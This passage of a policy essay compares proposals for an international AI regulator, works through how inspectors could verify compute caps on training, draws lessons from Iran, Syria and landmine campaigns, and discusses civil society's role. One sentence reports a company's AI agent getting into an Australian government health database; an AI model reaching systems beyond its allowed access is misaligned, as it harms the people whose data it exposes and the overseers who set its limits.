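|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Artificial Intelligence Agency | Willing states at first, the whole world eventually | Collect evidence, support standards for testing and incident reports, help national regulators | Not specified | None specified |
| WAICO | Any state; 38 founders, including China, Russia and Brazil | Train people, match suppliers of AI with buyers, align rules and technical standards | Decisions of its Council | No penalties for companies |
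| OpenAI's idea | The United States, China and other leading governments | Set safety benchmarks, share information about risks, coordinate policy | High-risk uses, not defined | None described |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition that the United States and China would lead | Track chips, inspect data centres, stop large training runs and some research | A stated amount of computing | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

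WAICO is the only one of the four that states have signed. Twenty-nine signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, as well as Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Eight more joined soon afterwards, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37, none of them in the EU. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) gives a total of 38 by November, when China became the first to ratify. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

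The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. All members sit on a Council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs two thirds of the members present and voting. A meeting is valid only if two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 must attend, and if only 26 came and all voted, 18 could carry a decision. With only the first three members, two could hold a meeting, and both would have to agree to any decision. Magliveras therefore warns that WAICO could begin as little more than a deal between two countries.

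WAICO could still influence developers through technical standards, especially if its members buy only products that meet them. SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, asks whether this will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards. But WAICO is unlikely to restrict open weights, because one of its functions is to encourage open-source AI, and most of its members have few means of building such models themselves. On Völkerrechtsblog, Jianyun Huang argues for a WAICO with binding safety rules and compliance checks, which would be a much stronger organisation than the one states agreed to.

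Chesterman and Hall both served on the UN's AI advisory body. They want states such as Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea to start an agency without waiting for every country to agree, because "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". The agency would build on the existing network of government AI institutes, which already work together on measuring and testing models. It would not "license every model", which leaves open whether it would license the most dangerous ones. In an earlier proposal, Chesterman wanted an agency with the same name to enforce a ban on AI that people might be unable to control or contain. The newer version is easier for governments to accept, but developers could ignore the agency's standards unless member states made them law.

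In May 2026, Bloomberg reported OpenAI's idea for a global AI watchdog. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), China's membership would keep the two largest AI powers talking to each other. In July, Sam Altman called for a "simple framework" with a US-led forum, and Chesterman and Hall noted that he did not mention the United Nations. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The 2026 idea, as reported, includes none of these powers. A forum where the United States and China discuss accidents would not be a regulator, but it could still be valuable in a crisis.

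Of the four proposals, only MIRI's draft would clearly stop a developer from doing something. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and put those between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, or about twenty times the limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in one place would have to keep them at a monitored site. The draft would also forbid research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes. No state has signed it, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not exist yet.

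Other designs would replace private frontier development. Under Andrea Miotti's proposal for a Multilateral AGI Consortium, one international facility would do all the most advanced work, and everyone else would have to stay under a limit on computing power.

### How an inspector could check a limit on training

Most proposals for a cap base it on computing power because that is easier to measure than danger. Nobody outside a data center can tell how capable the model inside is, but a large training run is easier to detect because it needs thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.

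Suppose a treaty forbids any training run of more than 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in California's frontier law. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100, and training uses 40 per cent of that on average. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip contributes

0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could use 100,000 chips for 29 days or 10,000 chips for 289 days. The table compares this limit with the one in MIRI's draft, assuming each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

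| Chips | Electricity needed | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 79 years | 289 days |

An inspector who enforces the higher limit can concentrate on very large data centres, which are hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. The lower limit covers much weaker models, but a thousand chips could exceed it within a month and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Newer chips are several times faster than the one in this example, so violators would need fewer.

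Inspection would begin with every government listing the data centres on its territory above a certain size, and the operators reporting how many chips each one had and how they used them. Suppose an operator reports that, over the past 90 days, a centre with 50,000 chips used 20,000 of them for a single training run and 30,000 to answer customers' questions. The training run took 20,000 × 90 = 1.8 million chip-days, or about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, which is within the limit. But if the operator had secretly moved about 12,200 of the other 30,000 chips to the same run, it would have broken the limit, and counting the chips would not reveal this.

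Inspectors would then compare the declarations with records of chip sales. This is more feasible because only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips. Suppose manufacturers have delivered 200,000 chips to a country. Inspectors find 170,000 at declared sites, and the owners can prove that they scrapped 10,000. The missing 20,000 chips could reach the limit in 145 days, so inspectors would have to check the stock more often than that. The IAEA similarly bases the timing of its inspections on how long a state would need to turn missing material into a weapon.

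A registry would start with large gaps because many chips have already been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate.

During a site visit, inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry and electricity bills with the declared work. To find out what the chips had been doing, they would need records that the operator could not easily fake. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the whole run, and inspectors would rerun a few short, randomly chosen stretches to see whether these produced the same snapshots. To hide part of the run, a developer would have to invent a consistent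 false record.

Inspectors could also check how the chips are connected. Ordinary training constantly moves data between thousands of chips, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer by itself. If an operator claims that a data hall only serves customers, inspectors could therefore require slow connections between the groups. This check has become less reliable as developers use more reinforcement learning, in which models spend much of the training time producing answers, much as they do when serving customers.

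Challenge inspections are for places that a government has not declared. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can begin one at 12 hours' notice when one member accuses another. In 12 hours, a company could stop a training run and delete files, but it could not remove 100,000 chips. An inspection would therefore be much better at exposing a secret data centre than at proving what somebody had trained there. Past work is easier for nuclear inspectors to prove, because traces of uranium can stay on a wall for years.

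States must also be willing to make the accusation. In the first 27 years of the chemical weapons treaty, no member requested a challenge inspection, probably because a request might have provoked a counter-accusation and would have been embarrassing if it proved unfounded. An AI agency could avoid this problem by letting its own staff order inspections based on satellite images, electricity data or a whistleblower's report.

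Some of this would need technology that is not ready. The employees who signed the July statement had asked the US government to support such tools.

### What a training limit would miss

A limit on new training runs does not restrict models that already exist, including downloaded copies of open-weight models, which people can train further with far less computing than the original run took. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by measuring what is left, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the copy. A limit would also not have prevented last summer's breaches once OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models involved.

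More efficient methods also weaken a fixed limit every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was falling roughly threefold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, less than 4 per cent of the permitted computing. DeepSeek's V3 model, which competed with leading American models at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

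The agency could lower the limit as methods improved, but it would then have to watch more and smaller data centres. MIRI's draft would restrict research into better methods to avoid this. A ban on research would be much harder to check than a ban on large training runs, because a new method may start as a few pages of mathematics. It would also give officials power over what scientists may study and publish.

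Developers could also try to get around the limit by training several models just below it and combining them, spreading one run across data centres in different countries, or letting a finished model use more computing when it answers. The treaty would need rules for adding up related runs, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute which runs were related.

A 10^26 limit would therefore delay the most powerful models for some years and make it harder to build them in secret, but it would not keep dangerous abilities out of reach permanently. Wasil argues that international agreements should aim to gain time for research on how to understand and control advanced AI, rather than permanent delay.

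### Iran and Syria

Supporters of an international regulator often point to the IAEA, which has inspected nuclear sites around the world for decades. The agency examines the evidence and can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish a state itself.

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency investigated and eventually reported Iran to the Security Council, which first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the revelation. A frontier developer can train several generations of models in that time.

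The sanctions helped bring Iran to the negotiating table. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections, and other countries lifted sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States nevertheless withdrew in 2018, arguing among other things that the deal gave Iran too much and did not require enough inspection. Iran later exceeded the limits.

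In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its duties. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in nine days later, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. The agency had measured Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 440 kilograms before the attacks, but afterwards it could no longer say with confidence where the uranium was.

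The inspectors in Iran did most of what people could reasonably ask of them. They could not stop a government from abandoning a deal they had found to be working, or from attacking the sites they were supposed to inspect. An AI agency would depend in the same way on whoever was in power in Washington and Beijing.

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international teams supervised their removal and destruction, an achievement in the middle of a civil war. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights. Wasil notes that stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, has a veto.

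After Syria's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been connected with the country's chemical weapons programme, several times the number Syria had declared. Inspectors can do a good job at declared sites and still miss a large part of a programme.

The veto would be an even bigger problem for AI. Almost all of the leading developers are in the United States or China, which are both permanent members of the Security Council. A developer's country, or an ally with a veto, could block any attempt by the Council to punish it. An AI agency would need a penalty that takes effect without a Council vote, such as the loss of chip supplies or of access to other members' markets.

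The nuclear comparison is also too optimistic about how long a regulator would take to develop. The IAEA began work in 1957, and the NPT gave it a central role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. It got its strongest inspection powers only in 1997, after it had missed a secret programme in Iraq. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also convinced its founders of the danger. Governments do not yet agree on how dangerous advanced AI is, although the summer's breaches have made more of them take the question seriously.

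An AI regulator might find the most advanced chips easier to control than uranium, because they depend on a handful of companies, whereas uranium is mined in many countries. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print these chips, and South Korean companies make most of the special memory they need. A regulator supported by a few such countries could slow the spread of unregistered chips, though China is working hard to build its own supply.

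### Objections and replies

Governments are reluctant to let foreign inspectors into data centres that may hold military projects, customers' data and trade secrets. The chemical weapons treaty deals with similar worries through "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection. This works when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but it would defeat an inspection meant to find out what the computers were doing. Shavit's method is more promising, because a trusted on-site machine could repeat parts of the training and show inspectors only whether the results matched.

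Technical fixes will not satisfy a government that objects in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later Guterres warned about the risks of AI after Trump had played them down, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). Supporters of a supranational regulator can reply that sovereignty gives a country very little protection from models built abroad. A small state with no frontier developer would give up almost nothing by accepting inspections, and would gain some influence over decisions that already affect it.

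Rivalry between the United States and China is a harder obstacle. Each fears that the other would cheat while it kept its own promises. This distrust is a reason for inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites in 1987. But those inspectors counted large objects that changed slowly. A country that cheated on a training limit might get a decisive lead within months, so inspectors would have less time to catch it.

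Chesterman and Hall reply that the main conflict over AI is between public authority and private companies, and that all governments share it. They would let other countries build the agency first, without waiting for the United States and China. This coalition could agree on tests, publish the results and keep untested models out of its markets. Developers would take notice if those markets were large enough. But the coalition could not limit what American and Chinese companies trained at home, and its members would have to stand up to the United States, on which many depend for their defence.

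A regulator might also come to serve the companies it was supposed to control. Only a few thousand people understand frontier models well, many of them work for the developers, and an agency would have to recruit from this group. WAICO can accept money from corporations if its Council approves and the gifts do not distort its purposes. Rumman Chowdhury has proposed that all companies working on generative AI should fund a regulator unconditionally, so that none of them could threaten to withdraw its share. Limits on staff moving to the industry and a formal role for civil society would also help. National regulators have the same weakness, so it is not by itself a reason to do without a supranational agency, though it does call for careful design.

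The most troubling objection is that a body strong enough to stop everyone else could itself become dangerous. Critics such as Jeremy Howard argue that central control over frontier AI would favour companies that are already powerful and criminals willing to steal their models. One early proposal described a UN agency as the equivalent of a world government for containing AI. If one state or faction took control of such an agency, nobody outside could resist it.

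This danger depends heavily on which functions the agency has. An international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI would own the most powerful model, and whoever controlled the laboratory would control the model. An inspectorate would own no models, just as the IAEA owns no nuclear weapons, and would rely on its member states to act on its findings. It would therefore be less effective at stopping a determined violator, but much safer if the wrong people took it over.

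Even an inspectorate could protect the current leading companies. If the treaty capped only new training, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep selling models they had trained above the limit, while newcomers could not build anything as good. The treaty could apply the same limit to existing models, but hundreds of millions of people would then lose products they use every day. It could instead require the leading companies to share access on fair terms, which would help newcomers and poorer countries but would also spread powerful models more widely.

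## How civil society can help create such a body and be heard by it

Only states can sign a treaty that creates an international regulator. Civil society groups that want one for frontier models therefore need governments to propose it, and can offer those governments evidence, draft texts and help winning votes. Two earlier campaigns made substantial progress this way. One led to a treaty against landmines in five years. The other, started by a class of Pacific law students, led the International Court of Justice to set out what states must do about climate change.

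### The treaty against landmines

In October 1992 six non-governmental organisations, including Handicap International and Human Rights Watch, started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Anti-personnel mines were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, often long after the wars had ended. The campaign collected evidence from doctors and mine clearers, and its national branches pressed their own governments to stop using and exporting mines.

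Governments were already discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they restricted mines further but did not ban them. That October Canada invited the states that wanted a ban to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised even his allies by inviting them back to sign a treaty by December 1997.

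Austria wrote the first draft, and a small group of states including Norway, Belgium and South Africa organised the talks. At the final negotiations in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so no country had a veto. The campaign's representatives could attend and speak but not vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, failed to get it and withdrew. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

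The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty still led its members to destroy more than 50 million stockpiled mines and nearly ended the legal trade. It has no inspectorate, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes a yearly report on what each country is doing. Members can also leave, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did so between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia.

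### Why AI is harder

The landmine treaty could work without the largest military powers because many of its members had mines to give up. But most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, and restricting trade to pressure American and Chinese developers would cost them more than scrapping old mines. Armies could also fight without anti-personnel mines, whereas many governments expect AI to determine which countries are rich and powerful.

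Campaigners have tried to repeat the landmine strategy with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Human Rights Watch and six other groups founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The coalition now has more than 270 member organisations. It first sought a treaty through the CCW, where a few military powers, notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, have repeatedly blocked negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

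The campaign's supporters then went to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. Klare reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that in December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for informal talks that would include non-governmental organisations. This avoided the veto, but the talks were not treaty negotiations. In August 2026, almost fourteen years after the campaign began, Owuamanam was still urging states to conclude a binding treaty in *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026).

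The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began in September 2025, covers dangerous AI more broadly. It asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December. CIVICUS's interview *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* explains that the campaign gives examples but leaves the list of prohibitions to scientists and diplomats. That makes the call easy to sign, but it leaves sympathetic governments without a draft treaty like the one Austria presented for landmines. The campaign needs a government willing to set a place and a date for a treaty, as Canada did.

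### The students' climate case

In 2019 twenty-seven law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu wrote to the leaders of the region's governments, asking them to seek an advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice. The students set up an organisation, Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change, and young people elsewhere formed another to lobby their own governments. Vanuatu adopted the idea in September 2021 and spent eighteen months finding allies. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly requested the opinion by consensus, with 132 states as co-sponsors.

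An advisory opinion, unlike the Marshall Islands' nuclear cases, does not require any state to accept the Court's jurisdiction, but it is not binding, as *ICJ’s New Role* in the UC Davis Journal of International Law and Policy notes.

Private groups had no right to address the Court, so they worked through governments. Campaigners helped to write states' submissions, prepared oral arguments and spoke as members of official delegations, according to Robb and Prasad's *Both a ‘Global’ and an ‘International’ Court of Justice*. Cynthia Houniuhi, the president of the students' organisation, addressed the judges for Vanuatu and a group of Melanesian states. Campaigners also encouraged small countries to send their own citizens instead of hiring outside lawyers. Groups could send the Court their own papers, which it made available to the judges but did not treat as part of the case file.

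In its unanimous opinion of July 2025, the Court said that states must take great care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. This duty comes partly from customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as legally binding, so a country cannot escape it by leaving a climate treaty. The campaigners' influence on whether the Court heard the question is much clearer than their influence on its answer. The opinion matched much of what they had wanted, but Robb and Prasad, one of whom directs the students' organisation, accept that nobody can know how much the campaigners influenced the judges.

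The opinion has so far changed court cases more than climate policy. Tabak (2026), in *What Impact for the ICJ’s Ambitious Climate Case*, reports that a Dutch court cited it when ordering the Netherlands to help the Caribbean island of Bonaire adapt to climate change, though the government appealed. At the UN climate conference in November 2025, Saudi Arabia called any discussion of the opinion a "red line", and the conference president's concluding decision left it out. Tabak also blames poor preparation, saying that the government lawyers who had worked on the case did not brief the climate negotiators well enough and that many campaign groups were dealing with layoffs and budget cuts.

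In May 2026 the General Assembly called on all states to comply with the opinion (Le Moli, 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*). *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (UN General Assembly, 2026) lists the Netherlands and South Korea among the sponsors. Both countries are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Their support suggests that such a coalition could include countries with influence over developers, although it does not mean that these two would support a similar effort on AI.

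### Could the Court give an opinion on AI?

No government seems to have proposed asking the Court about frontier AI, and no campaign like the students' has emerged. The closest thing to a legal case for such a request is *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), which argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

Their argument starts from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats to people abroad. The danger need not be immediate. In Daniel Billy v. Australia (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee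 considered the threat to life from sea levels ten to fifteen years ahead.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires and that scientists do not agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe. That risk is much harder to measure and predict than sea levels. The main treaty on the right to life is also hard to apply to the leading AI countries, because China has signed but not ratified it and the United States maintains that it does not apply outside American territory.

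A narrower question might have a better chance, such as what a state must do to stop AI systems developed on its territory from harming people in other states. The duty to prevent serious harm across borders is much older than climate law. There is also a real example, since an American company's agent got into an Australian government health database in June 2026. An opinion that the United States had to supervise OpenAI more closely would not be binding, but other governments could use it in negotiations, and lawyers could cite it in national courts.

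The request would need a majority of the states voting in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Civil society groups campaigned successfully for such a request in 1994, when the Assembly voted 78 to 43 to ask the Court whether international law allows the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Two years later the Court answered that the threat or use of these weapons would generally be unlawful, but that it could not decide about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The nuclear powers kept their weapons. A similarly incomplete answer on AI could help a government argue that it was already doing enough.

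The process is also slow. The climate opinion came almost 28 months after the Assembly's request. If the Assembly asked about AI in March 2027 and the Court worked at the same pace, it would answer in July 2029. An opinion is therefore more useful for establishing what governments owe each other than for stopping a particular model.

### Rights inside a new body

If states created an AI regulator, its founding treaty could give outsiders rights they would not have to win again in every dispute. Existing organisations offer several models.

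| Right | Existing example | What outsiders can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer status | UN Economic and Social Council | Attend meetings and submit statements | No vote, and a committee of states decides who gets in |
| Access to documents | Aarhus Convention on environmental rights | Request information, normally with an answer within a month | Exceptions, including for trade secrets |
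| Seats with votes | International Labour Organization (ILO) | Vote alongside governments | Only workers' and employers' representatives get these seats |
| Complaints | Aarhus Convention | Make a government answer an accusation | The committee cannot force the government to comply |

The International Labour Organization gives people outside government the most power. Each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to its annual conference, and the last two can vote against their own government. A similar AI body could reserve places for, say, scientists and consumer groups.

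For AI, access to documents might matter more than votes. The treaty could require regulators to publish test results and incident reports unless publication would help criminals. An independent official should decide what to remove, since a company that redacts its own documents may hide information just because it is embarrassing.

### How the Aarhus committee handles a complaint

European and Central Asian governments, along with the European Union, created the Aarhus Convention in 1998. It gives people the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court. A committee of nine independent experts reviews whether the convention's members comply. Environmental groups can nominate candidates for the committee, and the member states elect the experts.

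Anyone can complain to the committee that a member is breaking the convention. They do not have to live in the country or show that they were harmed. They describe the facts, name the provisions they think the government has broken and say whether they tried the national courts. The committee rejects anonymous, abusive and plainly unreasonable complaints.

If the committee accepts a complaint, the government has up to five months to reply. The committee normally hears both sides in public and lets them comment on its draft findings. If it finds a breach, it recommends what the government should change. The convention's members, who meet every few years, can endorse the findings, caution the country or suspend its special rights under the convention, but they cannot fine it.

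In December 2008 the environmental law group ClientEarth used the procedure to complain that EU law made it almost impossible for charities to challenge EU decisions in court. The committee agreed, but in 2017 the EU resisted having the members' meeting endorse the finding, and the meeting postponed its decision. In October 2021 the EU changed its law so that groups could ask for a review of many more decisions, and the meeting endorsed the finding that month. It took almost thirteen years, but a charity got one of the convention's most powerful members to change its law without a binding judgment.

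Suppose an AI treaty required every member to ensure that outsiders test a frontier model before release, and a charity in Nairobi found that an American developer had skipped the test. The charity could complain against the United States without proving that the model had injured anyone. But by the time the government replied five months later, the developer might have replaced the model or thousands of people might have downloaded it. An AI committee would need a faster procedure for simple factual questions. It could give the government fourteen days to say whether the test took place and consider the rest of the complaint later.

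The procedure also depends on which countries join, because a committee cannot review a state that has not accepted the treaty. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the Aarhus Convention. The committee could still hear complaints against the AI agency itself, for example if the agency refused to release a safety report or ignored evidence from a researcher.

### An institution that philanthropists could start

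Some of this work could begin before states agree on anything. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, by a researcher and a director of the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (Harris and Deb, 2024), proposes that donors fund an interim body for three years. The body would employ 50 to 60 experts in one place and cost tens of millions of dollars. The donors could hand it over to the United Nations after that, or sooner if possible.

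The institution's first job would be to help governments write compatible AI laws. A small country that wanted developers to report serious incidents could get a draft law, a translation and engineers to answer legislators' questions. The institution would also write guidelines for testing models, help standards bodies work together, support public-interest research, and design a licensing system that governments could adopt later.

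The institution would have no power to make anyone use the system. A developer could refuse to apply for a licence, show its test results or let staff into a data centre. The institution could only make regulation cheaper and quicker for governments that had already decided to regulate. That would still be useful, because many governments lack experts, and companies find it harder to exploit differences between countries' laws when the requirements are similar. The United Nations has created its scientific panel and Dialogue since Harris and Deb wrote, so a new body would now have more reason to concentrate on this practical help instead of organising discussions.

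The proposed budget looks tight. If donors gave $30 million, the institution could spend $10 million a year, or at most about $182,000 for each of its 55 experts, including travel and offices. Frontier developers can pay much more. Funding the institution could also take money from existing groups. Harris and Deb estimate that US foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, with about a third going to governance and policy. That is roughly $17 million a year for governance, and the institution's annual spending would equal about 60 per cent of it. Their estimate is a minimum, and funding has probably grown since. No donor seems to have taken up the proposal.

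As a precedent, Harris and Deb point to Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, who promised $1 billion to UN causes in 1997. UN officials kept control over how the organisation used his money. Harris and Deb also mention the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–2019, about 9 per cent of its budget. The US contributed $893 million, about 15 per cent. Harris and Deb want checks on the power of donors to the AI institution, which would depend on its donors much more than the UN or the World Health Organization does. A donor who pays for the whole staff can change the staff's priorities just by hinting that the next payment is uncertain.

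### Whom these groups speak for

People who like AI as it is could reasonably object to giving Public Citizen or the Future of Life Institute a role in a regulator, because nobody elected these groups. Erman and Furendal's *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* offers a way to think about this objection by distinguishing "democratic agents", which make decisions on behalf of other people, from "agents of democracy", which strengthen democratic values such as transparency and accountability.

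A democratic agent needs authority from the people it acts for, given either directly by vote or indirectly through a body they elected. The International Committee of the Red Cross has indirect authority, because states gave it a role in monitoring the laws of war. An agent of democracy does not need this authority. Erman and Furendal's example is AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that examines automated decisions.

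Erman and Furendal apply the same test to AI companies, whose influence comes from their technical knowledge and economic power. A company can support democratic values by being open about its models, but it represents only itself when it advises a government. They think that groups whose moral authority comes from working for widely shared goals are more likely to receive a mandate from states in the future.

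The rights civil society should have depend partly on this distinction. A charity can submit evidence or a complaint without representing anyone, because the regulator can check the evidence and makes the decision itself. But a charity would need a mandate to vote on how large a training run to permit, because it would be deciding for other people. The ILO's workers' delegates have a better claim to vote than most AI groups would, since governments must choose them in agreement with the most representative unions, where such unions exist.

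Many governments at the United Nations are not democratic either. That is a good reason to let people criticise them from outside, but it does not give a particular charity the right to replace them, especially when charities disagree about whether to regulate open weights or which risks matter most.

The groups that take part are also far from representative of the world. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, part of a 2026 report by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, found that only 17 per cent of the groups it surveyed were trying to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. About a third wanted to, and nearly half did no such work. Groups lacked money and technical staff, and 38 per cent said developers' secrecy about how their systems work made it harder to hold them to account.

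Organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America face extra obstacles at international meetings. They must pay for long journeys and may not get visas, and many discussions take place only in English. Remote access is only a partial solution, because some groups have poor connections or cannot afford the data. A group in South Sudan told CIVICUS that these problems often kept the country's civil society out of AI discussions altogether.

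Repression distorts participation even more. CIVICUS reports that only 7.2 per cent of the world's people live in countries in its two best categories for civic freedom. In China, a group that campaigned publicly against the government's AI policy would take a serious risk. A regulator that listened to whoever turned up would hear many American critics of OpenAI and very few independent Chinese critics of DeepSeek. Chinese officials could then describe civil society as a Western lobby, and they might be partly right.

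Public consultations can bring in more people. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, report that two consultations before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 received more than 11,000 contributions. But respondents choose themselves, so they may be unusually worried or enthusiastic. Choosing people by lottery would give a fairer sample. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change selected 100 people from around the world this way. An AI regulator could ask a similar assembly how much risk people are willing to accept, and leave questions of fact to experts.

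Donors also influence which opinions are heard. Disha Verma, an Indian digital rights advocate, told CIVICUS that there was plenty of money for groups that wanted to work with AI providers on safety, but funding disappeared once they asked whether the police or welfare offices needed AI at all. Two of the largest donors to groups that worry about catastrophe, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. A group that depends on one of them has a reason to be careful about criticising the company. This does not prove that either man has influenced a group's position, and both supported work on AI safety before Anthropic existed.

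Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro want stable funding that protects civil society's independence. An AI regulator could require every participating group to name its main donors, and could pay for travel and interpreters from its own budget. Because that money would come from governments the groups may criticize, the treaty should fix the amount in advance and let an independent panel choose the recipients.
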